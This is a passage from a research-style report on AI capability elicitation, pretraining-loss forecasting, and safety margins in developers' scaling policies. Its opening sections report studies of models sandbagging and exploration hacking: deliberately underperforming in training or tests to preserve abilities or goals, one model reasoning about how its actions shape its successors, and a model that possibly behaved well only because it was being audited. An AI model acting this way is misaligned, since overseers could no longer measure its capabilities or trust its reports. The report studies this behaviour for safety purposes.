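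These results come from one family of models and one version of reinforcement learning, and the models reasoned openly about underperforming. A larger model might hide its underperformance better, or a stronger training method might overcome it. Still, the study shows that a flat training curve doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

Clymer thinks people can prevent the crudest exploration hacking by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it follows the instruction. Developers could automate this by having one model suggest the strategies a person would recommend after long thought, and another judge how competently the main model carries them out. A suspiciously weak attempt would go to a person, who would write a better one for the main model to learn from. This again requires someone who can recognize competent work.

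### What ordinary models have done

Evidence about models that nobody trained to sandbag is thinner, and much of it comes from artificial scenarios. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The test designers had supplied this motive, and the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

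Jang and colleagues also audited ordinary models. The researchers told the models, in varying detail, that they were in training, that strong results would lead to shutdown or retraining, and how they might respond. With little information, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. With full information and a suggested strategy, accuracy fell by about 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exploration hacking explains only part of this drop, because most models more often underperformed on the test without regard to training.

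In a second audit, twelve models could find the same information in files. An AI judge classed 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that models can plan such behaviour but rarely carry it out spontaneously. The 17.9% is a little hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but even the barest version of the scenario included information about the models' training, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they would do this in normal use.

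The most relevant observation so far comes from Højmark and Newman (2026), *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reviewing transcripts of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for Apollo Research, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later versions of itself, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it sometimes considered that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

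In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted, and it was not hiding ability. Apollo worries that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. Exploration hacking also needs this kind of reasoning. Jang and colleagues divide exploration hacking into five parts: awareness of training, a tendency to reason strategically, the ability to find a strategy, the willingness to act on it, and success in resisting the training. GLM-5.3 showed the first two without prompting. Nobody has reported an ordinary model completing all five.

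Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described something similar in its own models. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the models' reasoning in some scenarios was so convoluted that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model believed it was in training. If Højmark and Newman are right, the training that makes models more useful may also give them more practice in the kind of reasoning that sandbagging requires. They urge developers to look for it throughout training and to publish what they find.

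### Could a model elicit itself better than its developer did?

A model that has been sandbagging can outperform its test results without any new technique, by no longer sandbagging. Suppose the evaluators achieve a 10× gain and the model hides a further 3×. If the threshold was 27 before elicitation, they would place the upper edge at 26.0, but for this model it is at about 25.5. Any gains the model makes by its own efforts would lower the edge further.

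The model might start by writing a better scaffold, since a capable coding agent can already write one. It might also obtain more computing power. By the earlier estimate, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, so a model that evaluators tested on the smaller budget could gain that much without any new ideas. Whether it can get the tokens depends mostly on its permissions and the developer's security.

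A third route is training other models, which researchers have measured more directly. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a test and a small base model, which has learned only to predict text. The agent has to improve the model's performance on the test. It chooses the data and the training method, but may not use the test questions or swap in another model. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained.

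Later agents narrowed this gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Meta-Train, an agent method that uses GLM-5.2. It raised one small base model's average score from 4.5% to 30.0%, while the developer's official version scored 44.8%. It raised another's from 4.6% to 23.0%, while the official version scored 46.6%. The agent therefore achieved 63% of the developer's improvement in the first case and 44% in the second.

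The results behind these averages vary widely. In the first case, the agent's model beat the official one at calling software tools, by 92% to 84%, but solved none of the problems in a mathematics competition on which the official model scored 27%. The comparison also favours the agent, because it trained for one test at a time while the developers were trying to make a good general model. But a model trying to gain a dangerous ability might need only one narrow skill, so success on a single test can matter more than a low average.

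Giving the agents better tools can raise these results. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turns human experience of planning, preparing data, training and evaluation into skills that an agent can reuse. Agents with these skills did consistently better on *PostTrainBench* than agents with only a command line. A misaligned model could benefit from such published tools just as a developer does.

For now, developers seem to be better at fine-tuning than their models are. The base models in these tests had at most 4 billion parameters, and an agent would find it much harder to train a copy of itself, because it would need its own weights and a lot of hardware. In Epoch AI's test, agents recovered little of the gain from a recent human training method, which also suggests that they are weak at inventing new techniques. The model's most likely advantages over its evaluators are therefore hidden ability and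 larger budgets, at least until agents can train large models well.

As AI agents improve, developers may also use them to do the elicitation. A low score could then mean that the tested model lacks the ability, that it held back, or that the agent training it held back. Using an agent from a different developer would make it less likely that both have the same reason to hold back. Occasional runs by human engineers would help check the agent's effort.

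## Forecasting elicitable capability before a model is trained

Every test described so far requires a finished model. By then the developer has paid for the training run, and someone could steal the weights. A developer who wants the next model to fall inside the band has to estimate, before training it, what capabilities people will eventually elicit from it.

Such a forecast is a chain in which each quantity predicts the next:

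1. the compute and data the developer plans to use
2. the model's pretraining loss
3. its benchmark scores
4. its success as an agent on long tasks
5. its success after the best elicitation anyone applies

Each link starts from an uncertain number and adds an error of its own, so the range of possible outcomes widens along the chain.

### From compute and data to loss

*Pretraining loss* is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token in text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then over n tokens:

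loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, the same as for a uniform choice between two tokens. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are other names for the loss.

Loss falls quite regularly as training grows. Researchers often fit a formula of this kind, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

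loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No amount of training can bring the loss below E. A developer estimates the constants from small runs and extrapolates to the large one. The constants hold only for a given training method and type of data, so an outsider who knows only the computing budget can predict the loss badly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that because algorithms have improved, a model's loss is a much better guide to its strength than its total training compute. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer.

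The trend over time can also change abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about a year and a half at the old rate, compared with two and a half months at the new one.

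### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

OpenAI published those figures to support a proposal by its chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. They would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One milestone would be developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

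Loss has advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike benchmark scores, does not run into a maximum. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. They can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage Pachocki considers potentially risky.

The figures give some support to the idea that new abilities appear as loss falls. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A developer can use such a forecast to decide when to be careful, but not whether to prepare for better alignment research or better cyberattacks. Don't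 Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Differences in tokenization complicate comparisons of loss between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 12. The loss per token is 1.0 if the passage is cut into 12 tokens and 0.75 if it is cut into 16, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct for, which is true if the companies measure loss per character on the same text.

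### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

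| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Among the OpenAI models listed, a limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

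The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year's progress, given that Anthropic's best released models gained about 39 points in the less than two years between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, or 20 to 25 points a year. So two models with practically the same loss can differ by that much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this is equivalent to roughly a tenfold difference in effective compute, the full width of the band in the earlier hypothetical example. A developer who knows its own plans for reinforcement learning can narrow this error, but an outsider looking at the loss cannot.

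Second, a company under a cap could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. It might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on an objective other than predicting the next token. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie.

Third, a cap might push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining did better, but Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it was being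 audited. Pachocki worries that stronger pretraining could instead make models less safe, because models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists them as a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and named advances outside pretraining as a problem, so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

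Kaplan's first objection rules out using loss alone to place the upper edge. He describes loss as giving a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Loss can therefore show that a model is too strong, but even a high loss can't show that it is weak enough.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how quickly models become more capable at a given loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months and predicted each one's score on Epoch's public index from its release date and its loss, corrected for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved, so a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

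The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the steep fall in OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and has been training its models on more code. But among Ivanov's open models, it made little difference whether he used code, web text or a mixture.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share most of Kaplan's worries but would still welcome the limits. They think further post-training may already be able to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. To catch companies that inflate their models' loss, they suggest that auditors use a short training pass to elicit ability the company has obscured.

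### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling, so it follows loss less regularly than loss follows compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 only 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so hardly any room was left for improvement. Extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have greatly underestimated GPT-4's score, while extrapolating from GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have predicted a score above 100% for GPT-4.1.

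One remedy is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy straight from the training budget. If developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly and a model trained with ten times the compute answers 60%. The negative natural log of accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a factor of 0.74. Another tenfold increase would reduce it by the same factor to 0.38, which corresponds to 69% accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolates better than predicting it through an intermediate step, as one would expect if each extra step adds error. The direct method still assumes that the small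 runs and the large one differ only in size.

People outside AI labs seldom have small training runs from which to extrapolate. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed *observational scaling laws*, which use only published scores. They compared about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between them. Within one family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers could then use weaker models and simpler tests to predict results on harder tasks, including GPT-4's performance as an agent.

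*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in 2025 by Govind Pimpale and colleagues, applied similar methods to agents and made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation. It compared six methods on past data and used one that predicts a model's general ability rating from its release date, then the agent's score from that rating. For the start of 2026, it predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified of 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 74% in a minimal scaffold, well above the first forecast, and about 81% in Anthropic's own tests, slightly below the second. The gap between the two scores was about 7 points rather than the predicted 33, which fits the evidence that stronger models depend less on their scaffold for software work.

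### METR's trend and the people who extrapolated it

The best-known forecast of agent ability extrapolates METR's time horizon, here the length of task a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America reports a doubling every four months, or three a year. Two doublings multiply the horizon by 4 and three multiply it by 8, so the choice of trend alone changes a one-year forecast by about a factor of two.

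Cotra revised her forecast after about seven weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. By March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check.

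The measurement was already very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than its predecessor or already past the whole range Cotra had given for December. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker on work that requires judgement. According to the update's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which makes them harder to extrapolate.

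Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere the straight line is about right. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models that crossed the 2-to-30-minute range gained almost four doublings easily, so a trend fitted through those years may overpredict later growth.

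Critics think the extrapolations are already much too high. Besides the 33-fold gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal work, Naam finds a 41-fold gap at Google. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* comes out more than 100 times too high for both companies. Cotra's forecast was too low for METR's tasks, but such forecasts can still be too high for everyday research because the tasks differ so much. Alignment research is more like everyday research, so a horizon trend may set the threshold for useful alignment work too low and still be roughly right about a cyberattack that a program can score.

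Forecasters who know these problems still revise their estimates by years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that after METR's assessment of Anthropic they all expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

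### Forecasting the elicitation gain itself

The last link has the least data behind it. Researchers working on SaferAI's risk assessments took Davidson and colleagues' survey of post-training enhancements and asked how fast the compute-equivalent gain grows over time. They had in mind models that a developer has released or a thief has stolen, since people go on adding enhancements to those for years. If the available gain grows by a factor r each year, then after t years:

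added gain in powers of ten = t × log₁₀ r

A small error in r matters more the longer people keep the model. Over three years, r = 2 adds 0.9 powers of ten, while r = 4 adds 1.8.

The researchers made only very rough estimates and said the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how enhancements combine. If two enhancements each give a 5× gain and work independently, together they give 25×, but if they fix the same weakness, together they give little more than 5×, which is about 0.7 orders of magnitude less. They also wanted measurements on dangerous tasks, because an average over ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to them.

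A developer with an existing model can instead run it a few times and predict how it would do with many more attempts, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss on its professional hacking set. Such predictions work when the initial runs include some successes. Ten failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 26%. They can't show whether the true rate is 1%, which would give a hundred attempts a 63% chance of at least one success, or 0.01%, which would give them a 1% chance.

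Single long attempts pose a similar problem. Success on one task follows an S-shaped curve as the token budget grows, so runs with too few tokens don't show the budget at which success starts to rise. Evaluators can estimate that budget from shorter tasks, using the AI Security Institute's power law relating tokens to human completion time. Under this law, a task that takes humans 100 times as long needs between 25 and 100 times as many tokens.

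For a model that doesn't exist yet, the developer has to use the previous model's capability curve. Newer models have usually made better use of large budgets, so that curve will probably underestimate how much the new model gains from them.

### A range carried through the chain

Suppose elicitation helps research and danger equally, and the band before elicitation runs from 26 to 27, as in the earlier invented example. A developer plans a model at x = 25.5 and expects a 10× gain from elicitation. The model should perform like a model without elicitation at 26.5, in the middle of the band.

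The ranges below are assumptions, each meant as a 90% interval. They are converted to one scale, on which a year's progress counts as one power of ten and as 20 to 25 points on Anthropic's index, and the time horizon doubles every four months.

| Link | Assumed error | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and data to loss | effective compute 1.6× too high or too low | ±0.2 |
| Loss to index score | 7 points either way | ±0.3 |
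| Index score to time horizon | one doubling either way | ±0.3 |
| Time horizon to elicited performance | gain between 4× and 25× | ±0.4 |

If the four errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.6

The forecast runs from 25.9 to 27.1, a range of 1.2 powers of ten. The band between the usefulness and danger thresholds is 1.0 wide, so the forecast includes models too weak to be useful and models over the danger threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, a developer aiming at the middle of the band has about a 9% chance of producing a model over the danger threshold.

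The errors may well be correlated. A new training method, like the one behind the reasoning models of 2024, could raise index scores, agent performance and the gain from extra tokens together. If every error were in the same direction, the range would run from 25.3 to 27.7, more than twice the width of the band. The assumed ranges are also fairly narrow. Seven points is a third of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, and the interval for Opus 4.6 covered more than three doublings.

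Measuring the loss after pretraining removes the first error but reduces the total only from ±0.62 to ±0.58. Running the finished model as an agent removes the next two errors and leaves ±0.4, the first total narrower than the band. On these numbers, a developer learns much more from testing the model between the end of training and its first real use than from any forecast, provided the model performs as well as it can in the tests.

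## Safety margins for elicitation gains still to come

Testing a finished model leaves less uncertainty than forecasting does, but it still leaves some. A developer who wants to stay below the danger threshold therefore has to stop some distance short of it, and that distance is the *safety margin*. A margin that is too small lets a dangerous model pass, and one that is too large makes the developer give up models that would have been safe and useful.

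### What the margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers measurement error, which arises because a test has a limited number of tasks and an agent's results vary from run to run. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the top of its 95% interval was 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that difference is about ten months of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten months is about 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute. This part of the margin may be growing, since Kinniment and colleagues find capabilities increasingly hard to measure.

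Another part covers the elicitation gap on the day of the test, which is how much more someone else could already get from the model. The rest covers gains that people find later. In powers of ten of training compute:

margin = measurement error + elicitation gap on the day + later gains

With the elicitation used in the test, a model of strength x performs like a model of strength x + g_test without elicitation. The tested model passes if x + g_test + margin is below U₀, the strength at which a model without elicitation would become dangerous.

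For a closed model, the safety margin only has to cover elicitation gains that arrive before the next test and during the time it takes to act on a bad result. If the available gain grows threefold a year, as Anthropic once informally estimated, it roughly doubles in eight months, which adds 0.3 powers of ten to the margin.

For open weights, the period has no end, because nobody can recall the copies after a later test. At the same rate, three years adds 1.4 powers of ten and ten years adds 4.8, a factor of nearly 60,000. Such a large gain is hard to believe for one fixed model, so the gains presumably slow down at some point, but nobody knows where. People who hold the weights can also train the model on things it never learned.

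An old open model eventually stops mattering if newer ones overtake it. If the strongest open models improve tenfold a year while enhancements improve the old one threefold, the old model falls behind by a factor of about three each year. A developer who relies on this is assuming that someone else will release something more dangerous. Releases justified this way can cross the threshold through a series of small steps.

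### METR's scheme from 2024

METR (2024) published early guidelines for elicitation and an example protocol for turning the results into decisions. Both deal with AI that can do harmful work by itself. METR wanted a small team to be able to finish the evaluation in about a month with a few million dollars.

The team begins with basic elicitation, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue goals, and giving it the best scaffold available. If several versions exist, the team uses the one that performs best. It then makes improvements using a set of practice tasks, and keeps the scored tasks separate so that the improvements don't fit those tasks alone.

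Next, the team reads the failed attempts and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them.

| Failure | Example | On practice tasks | On scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (easy to fix and unrelated to ability) | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real (no obvious fix) | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
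| Trade-off (a fix here may cause trouble elsewhere) | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important ones | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and its 60 failures consist of 15 spurious ones, 10 trade-offs and 35 real ones. Its score is 55 if the team counts only the spurious failures as passes, or 65 if it also counts the trade-offs. Adjusting the score this way saves the team from building every improvement in advance, but the safety margin still has to cover the chance that somebody later finds a way past some of the 35 real failures.

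Sorting failures takes judgement, which a developer could abuse. METR therefore says that developers should never use reruns to lower the total, and that a significant fall is evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can also read the transcripts and check the stated reason for each failure. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The protocol then converts the results into a time horizon. METR grouped its tasks into seven levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the level before. Adding up the success rates gives a total L, and:

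horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the first five levels, and at none on the last two, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the developer has promised to be 95% confident that the model is below a threshold, the team repeats the tasks until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, or treats the model as above it. METR saw little point in requiring 99% confidence, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

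The developer then applies the margin by adjusting the score upwards for planned scaling, or for some number of months of further elicitation, and comparing the adjusted score with the threshold. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking both declarations afterwards, by asking another team to try to beat the score and by comparing the projections with what the model later achieved.

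METR did not say how large the margin should be. It offered one very cautious limit, saying that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in effective compute. Current models have far longer horizons, so this limit cannot rule out that risk for them. METR had hoped that its work on GPT-4 agents, where further elicitation raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, would inform the margin. But that work is a weak basis for a margin because the difference is uncertain and the tasks were mostly ordinary.

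Assumptions about elicitation can also go out of date quickly, as the protocol shows. METR set the minimum token budget at twice the cost of having a person do the same task, partly because agents in 2024 rarely made good use of much more. In AISI's later cyber tests, most models were still improving at 50 or 100 million tokens. At the report's exchange rate between inference and training compute, a token budget ten times larger is worth about 0.7 powers of ten of training compute. A developer who relied on the 2024 observation would have left this gain out of its safety margin.

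If a capable team spends a month trying to get more from a model and gains little, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and later progress elsewhere may greatly reduce the effort needed.

### A margin in powers of ten

Suppose evaluators test a model with a modest token budget and a simple scaffold, but expect an adversary to have 100 times as much inference compute and a scaffold that improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

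1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute is 2 powers of ten. At 1.4 powers of ten of inference for one of training, it is worth 2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.4.
2. The scaffold is worth log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7.
3. The total is about 2.1, equal to roughly 130 times the training compute.

This margin covers only the elicitation gap on the day of the test. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it equals about two years of progress.

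The total may be too high because the two gains can overlap. Many scaffolds, like the programming agent LATS, work by using more tokens. If the scaffold in this example helps only by using tokens the adversary has already counted, the total is 1.4 rather than 2.1, or 27 times the training compute instead of 130. Scores also level off on many tasks, so the last part of a hundredfold increase may add little.

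A larger token budget and a better scaffold can also produce a combined gain larger than the sum of their separate gains. For example, a scaffold that summarizes earlier work lets an agent use millions of tokens it otherwise could not. Adding the separate gains is therefore a reasonable first guess, but not a guaranteed upper limit. Testing both together on even a few tasks would be more informative than any rule for combining separate estimates.

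Adding up the worst case for each part of the margin makes it even larger. Suppose measurement error, today's gap and later gains are each expected to need a margin of 0.3, but each could plausibly need 0.4 more. The three worst cases add up to 2.1. If the errors are independent, the worst cases will rarely occur together, and a margin of 0.9 + 0.4 × √3 ≈ 1.6 gives similar protection. Independence is doubtful, though, because one new technique could both widen today's gap and speed up later gains.

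The further a margin exceeds the true gap, the more safe models it rules out. With the invented edges from earlier, a plain model becomes dangerous at 27. If the evaluators' own set-up adds nothing, a margin of 2.1 puts the limit at 24.9. A developer who gets a tenfold gain for research has a lower edge of 25.0, so no model is both useful enough and permitted. But if the gains overlap completely, the true upper edge is 25.6. The margin has then ruled out every safe and useful model between 25.0 and 25.6, a band about 0.6 powers of ten wide that the strongest models would have taken about seven months to cross.

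The cheapest way to recover that time is to test with more of the resources an adversary has. If the evaluators spend the 100-fold budget themselves, the 1.4 powers of ten move from the margin into g_test, and any overlap or plateau shows up in the results. Testing costs more, but a few weeks of large runs are a small sacrifice compared with the half-year of alignment research that a developer would otherwise forgo.

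### Anthropic's buffer and its replacement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests to establish a buffer of six times the effective compute (0.78 orders of magnitude) between a model and the danger threshold.

The sixfold buffer was small. The 2024 version of the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. In six months, tenfold growth a year adds 0.5 powers of ten of effective compute, and threefold growth in enhancements adds 0.24, for a total increase of about 5.5 times. This ordinary progress would use up nearly all of the buffer, leaving almost nothing for measurement error or an elicitation gap on the day of the test. The 130-fold margin in the example is more than 20 times as large as the buffer.

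The buffer, by contrast, failed because nobody could tell whether a test established it. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from both problems to be small at the time, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

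In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. Developers of its tests now had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. A later version of the policy allowed Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

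Anthropic's reasons are hard to object to, since a number that no test can support gives false confidence. But "sufficiently far" is much harder for an outsider to dispute than a factor of six. A developer could have kept a deliberately generous number and said it was a guess.

The current policy, version 3.4, has no numerical buffer either. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines limit how long new gains can build up before someone looks at them.

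### Early warnings in other rules

A developer can also set a lower threshold that a model should reach well before the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used early-warning tests with an alert meant to go off if a model might reach the dangerous threshold before the next round of testing. The level that triggers the alert therefore includes a margin for later gains.

In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR included in its December 2025 comparison, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development. Microsoft's scale for weapons risks has four levels, and the medium level covers giving an expert some help with a known threat. Reaching one level gives warning of the next, but the levels aren't safety margins, because a model that tests just below High could already be above it with better elicitation.

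Warnings also depend on when companies evaluate their models. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison addressed the timing and frequency of evaluations. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

The EU Code of Practice goes further than these voluntary policies. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation in the assessment, later capability gains, and weaknesses in the developer's safeguards. The first two correspond closely to the gap on the day and the later gains in the formula above. The Code gives no number for the margin, so a regulator has to judge each developer's reasoning. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set their thresholds, and allows for several tiers.

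### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and development works as an early warning. The company added it in 2024, reasoning that such abilities could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances and could be an early sign that AI would automate research in other fields. A model that speeds up AI research need not be catastrophic in itself, but it can quickly bring the other dangers much closer.

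Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- The models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

For the second case, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" overall capabilities progressing at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

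Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold in that year and 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

Anthropic changed this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the definition refers to the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

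In February 2026, under the previous policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the corresponding threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Its first Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low.

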